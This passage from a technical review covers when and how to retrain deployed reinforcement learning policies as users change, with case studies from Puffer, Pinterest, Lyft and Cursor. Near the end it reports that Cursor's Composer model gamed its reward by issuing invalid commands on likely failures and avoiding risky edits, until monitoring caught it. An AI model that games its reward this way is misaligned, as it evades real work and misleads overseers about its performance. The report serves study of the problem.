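| Best dates in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

The alarm led to the same number of retrainings at both costs because it does not take cost into account. UPF came very close to the best possible result when retraining was expensive, but when retraining was cheap, it retrained less than half as often as it should have. Over the full range of costs, UPF did best on six of the seven datasets and came a close second on the flight-delay dataset.

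Regol and colleagues also give a quick way to rule out retraining. Suppose that training on one more period of data never changes the error rate in any period by more than *L*. Over *T* periods, the best number of retrainings is then at most

T − √(α / L)

With ten periods, α = 0.9 and *L* = 0.01, this comes to about 0.5. Since that is less than one, the operator should keep the current model throughout.

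UPF would be harder to apply to a policy than to a classifier. The main experiments started with models from seven earlier periods, whereas a policy may have had only two or three releases. A classifier's past errors are also easy to calculate once the correct answers arrive, but to estimate how an old policy would have performed with later users, the operator needs off-policy evaluation or a good simulator.

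### Nine hundred days of daily retraining

The longest live comparison comes from Puffer, a television streaming service. It does not involve a reinforcement learning policy, because retraining changed only Fugu's predictor of arrival times, which works inside a conventional controller.

*On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* compares two versions of the predictor, one retrained every day on a million random samples from the previous two weeks and one trained in February 2019 and never retrained. Over almost 900 days, daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17% and cut stalled time by 4.17%. The effect on stalls was erratic, with the retrained version stalling half as much as the frozen one in some months and twice as much in others.

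The paper attributes the small gain to random sampling, which picks up few of the unusual connections where video stalls. Plume addresses the same problem. Doubling the sample had almost no effect.

Its alternative, Memento, keeps more of the rare samples. It groups similar records into batches and measures how similar each batch is to the others. When its memory is full, it mostly discards batches that closely resemble many others. It retrains only when the stored samples cover enough situations that were missing from the last training set.

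In a 292-day live test, Memento retrained seven times, four of them in the first eight days. Viewers' video stalled for 14% less time with Memento than with the frozen predictor, but picture quality was about 0.1% lower. The results varied considerably from day to day, and on some days video stalled less with the frozen predictor.

The paper reports that Memento reduced stalls 3.5 times as much as daily retraining did, but Puffer discontinued the daily version 17 days after the Memento test began, so this figure compares results from different years. Replays of older data support the main finding. In all three six-month periods, Memento's predictions for difficult downloads were better than those from random samples.

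Memento was less successful when it kept every rare sample. A version that always discarded the most crowded batch gradually filled its memory with noise, retrained 14 times, and lowered picture quality by 4.4%. The standard version discards some rare batches at random, which removes noise while usually keeping patterns that recur.

An operator's choice of training data may matter more than how often they retrain. The 900-day result is also a reason not to assume that a service needs frequent updates just because its conditions keep changing.

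### Schedules and alarms

Retraining on a fixed schedule has a predictable cost and does not need a detector. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) were not very worried about slow, expected changes because they found that frequent retraining dealt with them. They had more trouble with missing or corrupted data, which made performance fall sharply. Scheduled retraining does not prevent this, and it may use the corrupted records to train the next model.

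An alarm can prevent needless retraining, but someone has to choose its threshold. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that "no one knows" how to choose it. Another, who worked on recommender systems, said that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Teams that receive too many alerts may silence them and miss a real fall in performance. An alarm is therefore a better reason to diagnose the cause than to retrain automatically.

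Regol and colleagues compared schedules with alarms, though only for classifiers. At the 5% significance level, the ADWIN alarm had a lower overall cost than the fixed schedule on six of the seven datasets. Two other alarms had a higher cost than the schedule on five of the seven. The choice of alarm therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between an alarm and a schedule.

*ADORN* (Subudhi, Chirumamilla and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to decide when to retrain models that forecast traffic in a mobile network. The program observes the average and variance of recent traffic, then either retrains a forecaster or leaves it alone. It receives a reward for retraining when the forecast error is above 25% or waiting when the error is below that level, and a penalty for the wrong choice.

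| Method | Retrainings in eight decisions | Final forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Always retrain | 8 | 15–16% |
| Choose at random | About 4 | 18–19% |
| ADORN | 1–3 | 17–18% |

ADORN avoided most of the retraining, but its error was about two percentage points higher. It was not compared with the obvious alternative, an alarm that triggers retraining whenever the error passes 25%. The reward uses the same threshold, and the system already calculates the error before each decision, so such an alarm would make the rewarded choice every time. The test also left out less frequent schedules, such as retraining at every fourth decision.

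Lu and colleagues found no comparison of scheduled and alarm-triggered retraining for reinforcement learning policies in Open RAN. Results for classifiers and forecasters may not apply to these policies, because each new policy changes the data that the next alarm or scheduled retraining will use.

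## Retrain on data from the changed population

An operator who decides to retrain must choose the training data. Training on records from before the change may fit the policy to a mix of users, or a set of habits, that no longer exists. Records from after the change describe the current users, but there may be too few of these records to learn from. The right choice depends on the kind of change.

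| Kind of change | Records that suit it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden and lasting | Only those since the last change point | Too few records |
| Gradual | A sliding window, or all records with older ones weighted down | Forgetting too fast or too slowly |
| Recurring | Older records from the same season or weekday | This year may differ from last year |
| New mix of familiar users | Old records, reweighted to the new mix | Responses may have changed too |

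### How much of the past to keep

*DARLING* notes that discarding all data from before the last change point makes sense when changes are rare and large. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2021) simulates programs that repeatedly choose among options whose rewards change abruptly. The program that restarted learning at each true change point did best, and the one that never discarded old data did worst. However, operators can only estimate when a change happened, and a recent change leaves little data to train on. In the Intern Health Study, training only on the weeks after the detected change produced a worse policy for paediatrics interns than training on every week.

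When a population changes gradually, there is no single date at which to cut the log. A sliding window keeps only the most recent records, dropping the oldest day as each new one is added. Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) explain in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* that a long window biases the estimate by including outdated records, while a short one leaves it noisy.

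A simple calculation shows how the best length depends on the speed of change. Suppose the value of a prompt moves steadily by *d* a day, and the app records *n* independent rewards a day with standard deviation σ. The average over the last *W* days lags behind the current value by about *dW*/2, and its sampling variance is σ²/(*nW*). The expected squared error is therefore about

(dW/2)² + σ²/(nW)

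which is smallest at

W = (2σ² / (n d²))^(1/3)

With 100 rewards a day and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best window is about 4 days if the value changes by 0.01 a day, and about 17 days if it changes by 0.001. Liu and colleagues point out that this rate is usually unknown, and they found that even a short window can introduce enough bias to make the confidence interval invalid.

Another option is to keep all the records and reduce their weight with age. If the weight falls by 10% a day, a record loses half its weight in about a week, and the whole log is equivalent to about 19 days of equally weighted data. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits* (2023) notes that this can work better than a hard restart when change is gradual. Weighting by age recovers more slowly from a sudden change. Ten days after the change, the old records still carry 35% of the total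 weight, compared with 29% for a 14-day window, which drops the last of them four days later. Puffer's daily retraining combined the two methods by using a 14-day window and giving more weight to recent days. Yan and colleagues also started each day's training from the previous day's model, so data from before the window could still have some influence.

Forgetting old data worsens performance when nothing changes. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that using only a sliding window of recent data and gradually down-weighting older data are both close to the best possible when changes are abrupt. It also proves that any method whose losses grow only logarithmically in a stable environment must have losses that grow almost in proportion to time in some changing environments. In the simulations of *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary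 Settings* (2024), most methods with a window overtook the standard method after several abrupt changes, but they spent too much time trying inferior options if the window was too short.

Liu and colleagues propose a way to use old records without letting them bias the result. They train a model on old data to predict rewards, then correct it with new data:

estimate = average prediction for current users + average weighted error on new records

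The weights are the ones used in off-policy evaluation. If the old model predicts 0.3 too much everywhere, the second term subtracts 0.3. The benefit comes from the differences between users that the model still predicts correctly. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the average prediction is known precisely, 100 new rewards with the model are as informative as about 280 without it. Liu and colleagues add a regression that rescales the old predictions to fit the new data, which introduces a small bias that vanishes as the new sample grows. In their recommendation tests, the method gave valid confidence intervals that were narrower than those from sliding windows. Liu and colleagues assumed that the dates of the changes were known.

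### Reusing last season's records

When a change recurs, older records may be more useful than the most recent ones. For example, data from last December can be a better guide to this December than data from November. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) groups records by a feature of their date, such as the weekday or season. To estimate how a policy will do next Saturday, the method gives records from past Saturdays a weight of about 7, because they make up a seventh of the log, and records from other days a weight of zero. A reward model trained on the whole log then adjusts for differences between Saturdays.

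Narrower groups make the match closer but contain fewer records, so the method tries several groupings and picks the one with the lowest estimated error. When Shimizu and colleagues simulated rewards that depended little on the season, their method did about as well as conventional ones.

They also trained policies on a month of logs from the Chinese video app Kuaishou and evaluated them on the following month. The reward was the time watched divided by the video's length. Their policy scored 1.60 when it grouped records by weekday and 1.67 when it chose the grouping itself, compared with 1.48 for the best conventional method. Chance could explain the difference, because the standard deviations over ten runs were 0.63 for the top policy and 0.31 for the conventional one. The scores are also off-policy estimates, since no viewer received recommendations from these policies.

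### Reweighting to a new mix of users

If the mix of users has changed but each type responds as before, old records are still accurate and only their proportions are wrong. The operator can correct this by giving each record a weight:

weight = type's share of users now / type's share of the old records

In a set of 1,000 records from the prompting app, 800 might come from responsive users and 200 from tired ones. To match a population that is half responsive, each record from a responsive user gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each record from a tired user gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Each group then counts as 500 records.

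The total is still 1,000, but the estimate is less precise because half of it now depends on 200 records. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

| Current mix, responsive/tired | Weight of a responsive user's record | Weight of a tired user's record | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50/50 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 640 |
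| 30/70 | 0.375 | 3.5 | 390 |

With an effective sample of 390, the margin of error is about 1.6 times as wide as with 1,000 equally weighted records, but it may still be narrow enough to guide a decision. In the prompting example, reweighting to the 30/70 mix gives an average of −0.12 for prompting everyone, so the operator learns without waiting for new data that the app should stop.

Reweighting works only if the log includes each user's type, or something closely related to it, such as tenure. Without that field, the operator can't tell which records need more weight. If the policy observes the type and already chooses well for each type, reweighting changes nothing important.

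Shimizu and colleagues require two conditions for this kind of reweighting. Rewards for the same user and action must not have changed, and every kind of user in the new population must appear in the old log. If responsive users have also begun to tire, for example, the reweighted average describes how they used to respond. If night-shift workers have just joined and are missing from the log, the formula divides by zero. Leaving them out avoids the error, but the policy is then trained only for the other users.

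### Why some actions must be random

Fresh records don't help much if the policy always acts in the same way, because they still show nothing about the actions it avoids.

A policy that is almost deterministic has nearly the same problem. Suppose the app skips one prompt in 1,000 at random. In 10,000 decisions, only about ten show what happens without a prompt. Off-policy evaluation has to give each of those ten a weight of 1,000, so one unusual user could determine the result.

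Randomising a small share of decisions solves this. If the app makes 100,000 decisions a day and randomises 1.25% of them equally between its two actions, it collects data on 625 decisions a day in which it sends no prompt. When 80% of users are responsive, this lowers the average reward by only about 0.6%.

Pinterest uses the same rate in a much larger system, which Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*. When someone opens the home feed, a ranking model predicts how the person will respond to each of about 2,000 images and links. The feed orders them by a weighted sum of these predictions. For each request, a policy sets two of the weights, one for saving an item and one for viewing it alongside related items. Each weight has seven possible values, giving 49 combinations.

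The system picks a combination at random on at most 1.25% of requests and logs the probability of that choice, 1/49. Zhou and colleagues trained the policy on 14 days of these records and tested it on records from seven other days. They estimated a new policy's reward by averaging the rewards from requests where the random choice matched the policy's own, about one in 49.

They then ran three versions of the policy for two weeks, each on 1% of traffic. The offline estimates ranked the versions correctly but were less accurate about the size of the effects.

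| Version | Saves, predicted | Saves, observed | Related-item views, predicted | Related-item views, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours saves | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| Balanced | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| Favours related items | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

Pinterest's rule is to retrain this policy if engineers change which predictions it controls, or if those predictions shift so much that the learned choice of weights no longer holds. Not every update to the ranking model requires retraining. The feed can return to fixed weights while the system collects new random data. Zhou and colleagues give no numerical threshold for how far the predictions must shift. Because the rule depends on the model's predictions, it could miss a change in users that those predictions do not reflect. The policy's rewards cover only the immediate result of each request,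 so they do not show whether its choices make people return less often.

A rate of random choices that is high enough for the whole service may be too low for a new group. In a million requests, the system makes about 12,500 random choices. If a new group accounts for 1% of requests, only about 125 of those choices involve its members, which is two or three for each combination of weights.

### Retraining on the policy's own data at Facebook

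Instead of collecting a separate random sample, a team can let the deployed policy collect most of the data. Apostolopoulos and colleagues (2021) tested this at Facebook in *Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. After someone enters a wrong password, the policy either sends a login code, which costs money, or asks the person to try again. The reward balances this cost against whether people remain active on the site.

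The first policy was trained on three weeks of data in which each action had a probability of one half. Choosing at random produced 0.69% less monthly engagement than the learned policy and cost about 3.8% more, so Apostolopoulos and colleagues used data from the deployed policy, which explored at a rate of 10%, for later training.

They retrained with two algorithms and compared the resulting policies with the first policy for a month. Neither retrained policy was clearly better or worse. With DQN, monthly engagement changed by +0.06% ± 0.08% and cost by −0.17% ± 0.44%. A policy can therefore learn from its own data without getting worse, at least over one round of retraining. But the test did not include a known change in users, so it can't show whether retraining on this data would have been enough to recover from one.

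In their simulation, a log in which one action had a probability of 90% covered fewer kinds of situation than an evenly split log, and the policy trained on it earned less. The live policy may have avoided this problem because its choices differed between users. In the first live test, it sent codes after 36% of failed logins by people who logged in once during the test and 11% of failed logins by people who logged in several times. Both actions were therefore fairly common even before exploration.

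### Learning a policy for each period

Instead of choosing one stretch of the log, an operator can learn from all of it and keep the periods separate. Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization*, do this in three steps:

1. Divide the log into periods in which users respond in a similar way, and give each kind of period a label.
2. Train one policy on the records with each label, using the logged propensities to estimate how well other actions would have done.
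3. After deployment, choose among these policies according to recent rewards.

For the first step, they tried a change-point detector and a hidden Markov model. The Markov model assumes that rewards depend on an unseen condition, such as whether users are busy, which changes from time to time. It can give separate stretches of the log the same label, so one policy trains on the records from several busy periods.

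The model also helps with the third step. Suppose users open 50% of prompts in normal periods and 20% in busy ones, and the app initially considers both periods equally likely. If users open only one of the next five prompts, the probability of a busy period rises to 72%. The app then uses the busy-period policy with that probability, and updates the probability after each response. The full calculation also accounts for the chance that conditions have switched in the meantime.

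In a simulation with five actions and a change every 10,000 decisions, the best single policy earned an average reward of 0.550. Separate policies earned 0.601 with the change-point detector and 0.621 with the hidden Markov model. Hong and colleagues also built a simulator from Yahoo! click records, where click rates probably change smoothly.

| Method | Relative click rate, same six days as the log | Relative click rate, next four days |
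|---|---|---|
| Best single policy | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Separate policies, change-point detector | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Separate policies, hidden Markov model | 1.25 | 1.24 |

The advantage lasted into days not in the log. It also depended on the number of labels. With too few, each policy learned from a mixture of conditions, and with too many, each had too little data.

The method assumes that the policy's actions do not affect the hidden condition. That may be reasonable for holidays or news events, but not for users who tire because the app prompts them too often. The change-point version also looks for changes in the reward that the old policy earned, so it would miss a change that did not affect that reward, such as users becoming more responsive to prompts while the app sends none.

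### Training for a range of populations

An operator who expects further changes can train one policy for many possible populations. The resulting policy depends heavily on how the operator defines good performance across them. In the prompting example, suppose the share of responsive users could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, and the app cannot tell users apart.

| Policy | Reward at 80% responsive | Reward at 30% responsive | Largest loss compared with the best policy |
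|---|---|---|---|
| Always prompt | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Prompt 85% of the time | 0.58 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Never prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |

Never prompting gives the highest worst-case reward, because any prompting loses reward when only 30% of users are responsive. This avoids a loss of 0.12 but gives up 0.68 at the original mix. To minimise the largest shortfall from the best policy for each mix, the app should prompt 85% of the time. If every share in the range is equally likely, always prompting has the highest average reward, at 0.28. Domain randomisation, which trains on randomly chosen conditions, is normally used to maximise this kind of average.

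A better observation can make a policy robust with much less loss of reward. Prompting only the users who opened the previous prompt earns 0.20 when 30% of users are responsive and 0.63 when 80% are. It gives up only 0.05 at the original mix.

A robust policy can look better than it is if researchers report only how much its performance drops when the user population changes. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains AI agents with simulated users, some of whom are "weak" and leave out information the agent needs. In one test, the performance of agents trained with weak users dropped less when the user became weak, but only because they had done worse with strong users. They did no better with weak users than the other agents. Researchers testing robust training should therefore report the reward in each population as well as the drop.

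### What simulators add

A simulator can model populations missing from the log and actions that the deployed policy never takes, and it can provide far more experience than a live service. Yan and colleagues calculated that Puffer would need about two years of viewing data to distinguish reliably between two streaming algorithms whose true performance differed by 15%. Reinforcement learning depends on many such comparisons, so learning directly from viewers would be very slow.

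A simulator's weak point is its model of how users respond. Suppose it assumes that prompting a tired user gives a reward of −0.1, when the true reward is −0.6. If 30% of users are responsive, with a reward of 1.0 each, and the rest are tired, prompting everyone gives an average simulated reward of 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.23, so the policy learns to keep prompting. With real users, the average is −0.12. Simulating more users does not correct this error.

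Policies can also learn the quirks of one simulator. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) trained policies for spoken conversations with one of two simulated users, an older, rule-based simulator or a neural network that imitated real users. Policies trained with the rule-based simulator succeeded in 99.5% of conversations with it, but in only 45.5% with the neural network. Those trained with the neural network succeeded in 96.6% of conversations with it and 94.0% with the rule-based simulator.

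Using several simulators can reduce dependence on any one of them. *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) trained a policy with varied user models, but warned that errors in these models can quickly spread to the policy. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared real users with 24 simulators based on language models, in coding and writing tasks. It found a large gap in behaviour, but combining simulators with complementary strengths narrowed it. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reported that a new simulator, UserLM-2.0, raised the best score on the paper's measure of realism from 14.1% to 46.2%. The remaining gap to real conversations was about as large as that gain.

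An operator can test a retrained policy in a simulator that was not used to train it. If this simulator and the training simulator are built on the same wrong assumption about users, good results in both are weak evidence, so users' responses to a few randomised actions in the live service are a better check.

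## Adapt by switching policies or by continued learning

Full retraining takes time, and the users may change again before it finishes. When changes recur, an operator can respond faster by storing policies for past conditions and switching between them, as Samsung's policy bank does for mobile networks. Another option is continual learning, in which the policy keeps updating on data from live users, which suits changes that are new.

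| Change in users | Switching to a stored policy | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|
| Returns after a long gap | Works at once if the detector recognises it | May have to relearn what the policy has forgotten |
| Returns often while the policy is still training | Works, but the detector may lag behind | Works if the policy can observe which condition it is in |
| Has never happened before | Applies a policy that does not fit | Can learn a new response, but only by trying actions on users |

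### A separate expert for each workload

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework for computer systems whose workloads change. Its main test simulates a web service that sends each user request to one of several servers. One request in ten takes ten times as long as it should. The service can send a duplicate of a slow request to a second server and use whichever answer arrives first, but duplicates add to the load. The best wait before sending one therefore depends on how busy users keep the servers.

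Every half second, the policy chooses one of six waiting times, from 3 to 300 milliseconds, or turns duplication off. It earns more reward when the 95th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 5% of requests exceed, is shorter. The workloads come from one day of records from a large company's web services. The framework has four steps:

1. **Detect the environment.** The designer picks a few features that distinguish the workloads, in this case how often requests arrive and how long they take to process. A clustering algorithm sorts past data into groups, and a classifier assigns current data to one of them.
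2. **Explore once.** In a new environment, the policy tries a wide range of actions for about as long as a policy normally takes to train. It does not explore again when the same environment returns.
3. **Train a separate expert.** Each environment has its own policy, which learns only while that environment is active. This prevents catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data.
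4. **Guard performance.** A safety monitor hands control to a simple default policy when the system is in danger. In the web service, duplication stops when any server has more than 50 requests waiting, and the learner regains control once every queue is below 3.

*How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It*, a shorter version of the work by Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, measures how badly a frozen policy can perform. On two test workloads, a policy trained on a different workload had 95th-percentile delays 188% and 38% longer than policies trained for those workloads. Learning in the running system avoided this mismatch, but unless a safeguard was in place, exploration could make delays grow without limit.

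A controlled test switched among three workloads. When each workload lasted as long as a policy takes to train, separate experts did much better than a single policy, even one that could observe the rate and size of requests. When the workloads changed a thousand times faster, the single policy with those observations did as well as the experts, because its training included all three workloads throughout. A detector that was wrong 10% of the time did not lower the experts' performance.

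A common alternative is to keep one policy and train it on a store of past experience. Hamadanian and colleagues tried four kinds of store with DQN, and none worked best in every case. A small store lost its data on older workloads, and a large one held too little data on a workload that first appeared late. Combining a large and a small store solved that problem, but the policy then forgot a workload that had been absent for a long time. Using a separate store for each workload prevented this forgetting but worked less well for the workload that appeared late.

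The study also used two records in which the workload changed naturally. In one with slow, smooth changes, the experts cut delays by 22% on average compared with a single policy that kept learning, and by about half at best. The single policy had finished exploring and could only fine-tune its existing behavior. In the other record, quiet and busy periods alternated abruptly. The single policy did well in busy periods, when delays were far longer and dominated the reward, but poorly in quiet ones. A general-purpose change detector failed on both records. In the first, requests varied widely and the workload changed too smoothly for the detector to find clear breaks. In the second, the workload changed too quickly for the detector, which needs each workload to last for a minimum time.

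Hamadanian and colleagues fitted the groups in the framework's own detector to the same records they used for the test, which gave the detector an advantage it would lack in a live service. The results are therefore good evidence for using separate experts when the environments are known, but weak evidence that the detector would recognise a new environment.

A second simulation, of video streaming, comes closer to a user shift. Five groups of viewers replace one another, much as children might watch in the morning and adults at night, but the groups differ only in connection speed, not in what they watch. At first, the learner makes only the choices where a mistake does little harm, and a buffer-based rule makes the rest. The learner makes more of the choices as it improves. Separate experts performed nearly as well as policies trained in advance for each group and beat the buffer-based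 rule, but a single learner did not.

### Infer a user's type from responses

The web service can measure how many requests arrive, but an app may have no direct sign that a user's tastes have changed. In *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits*, Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2020) infer the change from the user's responses. A latent bandit is a decision problem in which the reward depends on the action and a hidden user type. In the non-stationary version, users switch between types over time.

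The method first uses past data to learn the average reward of each action for each type, and how often users switch. During operation, it keeps a probability *P*(*s*) for every type *s*. After action *a* produces reward *r*, it updates them:

new P(s′) ∝ Σ P(s) P(r∣a, s) P(s′∣s), with the sum running over all types s

The middle term gives more weight to types that explain the reward well, and the last term accounts for a possible switch. To choose an action, the method draws a type at random according to these probabilities and takes the best action for that type.

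Suppose that responsive users open 80% of prompts, tired users open 10%, and each kind has a 5% chance of becoming the other between decisions. The app starts with an 80% probability that a user is responsive. This falls to 47% after one ignored prompt and 20% after a second. It never falls below about 6%, because the user may have switched since the last prompt. One opened prompt raises it from 6% to 37%. When the app sends nothing, it gets no evidence, so the probability drifts back towards 50% and the app eventually tries another prompt.

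This is fast because the app only has to tell two types apart instead of relearning the value of every action. But like the method that learns a policy for each period of a log, it can't represent users who tire because the app prompts them.

In a simulation with five types, five actions and a change every 200 decisions, the method did much better than algorithms that restart learning when they detect a change. Hong and colleagues also built artificial users from the film ratings of 1,353 people. They sorted these people into five groups and combined one person from each group into a "superuser" whose taste switched about every 400 recommendations. The method learned its types from half the ratings and was tested on rewards based on the other half, so its stored types were slightly wrong. It still beat the alternatives, and a version that kept revising its stored rewards did best in the long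 run.

### When no stored type fits

A latent bandit assigns probabilities to its stored user types. These always add up to 100%, so the method always acts as if one of the stored types were correct. For example, a hypothetical app that has learned about two types of user would treat night-shift workers as one of those types, even if they matched neither.

| User type | Opens a morning prompt | Opens a noon prompt | Opens an evening prompt |
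|---|---|---|---|
| Early risers (stored) | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Evening users (stored) | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Night-shift workers (new) | 10% | 50% | 10% |

When a night-shift worker ignores a morning prompt, the app infers that the worker is probably an evening user. The worker then ignores the evening prompt, so the app rates an early riser as more likely. It alternates between morning and evening prompts and never tries noon, because noon is not the best choice for either stored user type. It earns 0.10 per prompt instead of 0.50.

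Hong and colleagues also account for this kind of error in their theory. If the stored average rewards are wrong by as much as ε, their limit on the total loss over *n* decisions includes a term ε*n*, which grows with each decision. Revising the stored rewards can shrink the error. In the example, revision would eventually bring the estimates for morning and evening prompts below 20%, and the app would try noon. By then it would have moved from recognising an old population to learning about a new one.

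The framework of expert policies can fail in a similar way. If its classifier assigns a new workload to an existing group, the system uses the wrong expert and doesn't start exploring. That expert then trains on data from outside its group, which may also make it worse at its original task. If the detector correctly identifies a new environment, the system must explore and train from scratch, so the stored experts save no time.

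An operator can check for a poor match by comparing actual rewards with the rewards the chosen type predicts. In the example, the predicted open rate for prompts is 60%, but users open only 10%. A long run of such results under every stored type suggests that the population is new.

### What Lyft updates from live matches

Every few seconds, the ride-hailing company Lyft gathers its waiting requests and available drivers and looks for the best set of matches. In the system that it introduced in 2021, the score for each match depends, as at DiDi, on *V*(*s*), a driver's expected future earnings at a given place and time. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* gives the basic update that follows each match:

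V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ^d V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here *r* is the fare, *d* is the length of the trip, *s*′ is the driver's situation at the destination, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose the driver's starting point is valued at $100, and a $25 trip leads to a location valued at $90. Ignoring the discount, this trip implies a value of $25 + $90 = $115 for the starting point. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises from $100 to $101.50. An idle driver is treated as making a four-second trip with no fare, which lowers the estimate slightly. Values therefore rise in places with many requests and fall where drivers wait.

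The values follow changes in the market. In Miami, they rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to that level several days later.

Because riders share drivers, Lyft could not test the system by assigning riders at random. Like DiDi, it instead switched a whole region at a time between the old and new systems, a design called a switchback experiment. In a simplified version with one-hour periods, one system, chosen at random, runs first, the other runs in the next hour, and the order reverses a week later. Lyft discarded data from just before and after each switch. Most measures took two or three hours to settle, so the real periods had to be longer than four hours.

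The tests covered all of Lyft's regions and lasted about a month. With the new system, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, and rider cancellations fell by 3%. The share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the additional revenue at more than $30 million a year.

However, Lyft's experiment compared the new matching system with an older one that did not use reinforcement learning. The new system both plans ahead and updates its values, and the experiment does not separate their effects. In DiDi's simulation of driver income, frozen location values produced at least two thirds of the gain that updated values did, so planning ahead may account for much of Lyft's improvement.

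### Cursor's two-hour loop

Cursor is a code editor with an AI model called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next change. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, the company described how it trains Tab on users' responses. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion is worth

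0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy therefore maximizes its reward by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and other details.

Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely if they earned a high reward and less likely if they earned a low one. This method needs data from the current policy, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh responses after every update. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

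The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms. For the same number of requests, the total number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main improvement was that programmers saw far fewer suggestions they didn't want.

In March 2026, Cursor reported that it had extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes) from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no serious decline. In randomised comparisons, Composer's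 edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor noticed during monitoring that the model was editing less, and changed the reward. Someone who saw only the drop in edits might have attributed it to a change in users' requests.

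Neither Lyft's result nor Cursor's isolates the benefit of adapting to changes in users. Tab's new model may have improved because it had more training or a better reward, even if programmers behaved exactly as before. A fairer test would be to train two copies of a policy with the same method and amount of data, one on users from several months ago and the other on current users. The difference in their performance with current users would measure the benefit of keeping the policy up to date. Researchers made a similar comparison for a streaming predictor on Puffer and found that daily retraining brought little improvement.

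### Should a deployed policy ever stop learning?

Behdin and colleagues argue that a policy should keep learning if it still receives a reward after release and is unlikely ever to be optimal. A real service is usually too complex for any policy to learn fully in a limited training period. The policy's own actions, outside events and new goals also change the service, and situations arise that never occurred in training. The reward measures how well the policy is performing, so freezing the policy wastes useful information.

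They accept some exceptions to continual learning. A program that has solved checkers has nothing left to learn, and a policy can't learn reliably from a reward that is missing or misleading. They also count automatic retraining as continual learning if the system itself decides when to retrain. They mainly object to waiting for people to notice a decline and act.

In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a frozen policy failed as friction increased, while one that kept learning continued to perform well. This case favoured continued learning because the change was steady and the old conditions never returned. More generally, they show that a better policy may exist, but not that a particular learning method will find it.

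Forgetting is one reason a continual learning method might fall short. Behdin and colleagues regard it as a weakness of neural networks rather than of continual learning as a goal. The distinction is reasonable, but operators have to use the methods available to them. In the web-service test, a single policy that learned continuously had lost its skill at handling one workload by the time that workload returned.

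Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. After training through many changes, a network may adapt more slowly than a new one would. The loss can be hard to notice because the policy may perform well until its users change again. An operator could check for it by training the current network and a new one on the same recent data and comparing how quickly they improve.

As long as a policy explores, some users receive actions with lower estimated rewards. A bad suggestion from Tab briefly distracts the user, but a bad choice in a mobile network could interrupt a call. Hamadanian and colleagues considered exploring a little all the time, but this produced poor policies in their early experiments, and the right amount of exploration was hard to set. Exploring once in each new environment worked better, though it depends on a detector that can recognise each one.

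Frequent releases also make validation harder. At one release every five hours, Cursor could release about 1,750 versions of Composer a year. If each had a 0.1% chance of a serious fault that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such release in a year would be about 83%. A month-long experiment like Lyft's would span 144 versions, so it would test the learning process rather than any single policy.

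Behdin and colleagues reply that frozen policies also become less safe as conditions change. They recommend testing policies throughout deployment and adding artificial changes during development to see how well a learner adapts. A continual learner should indeed be compared with a frozen policy that has aged, not one that has just passed its tests. But the case for continual learning is much stronger for a service like Tab, where feedback is fast and mistakes do little harm, than for a health app with slow feedback and vulnerable users.

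### The cost of unannounced change

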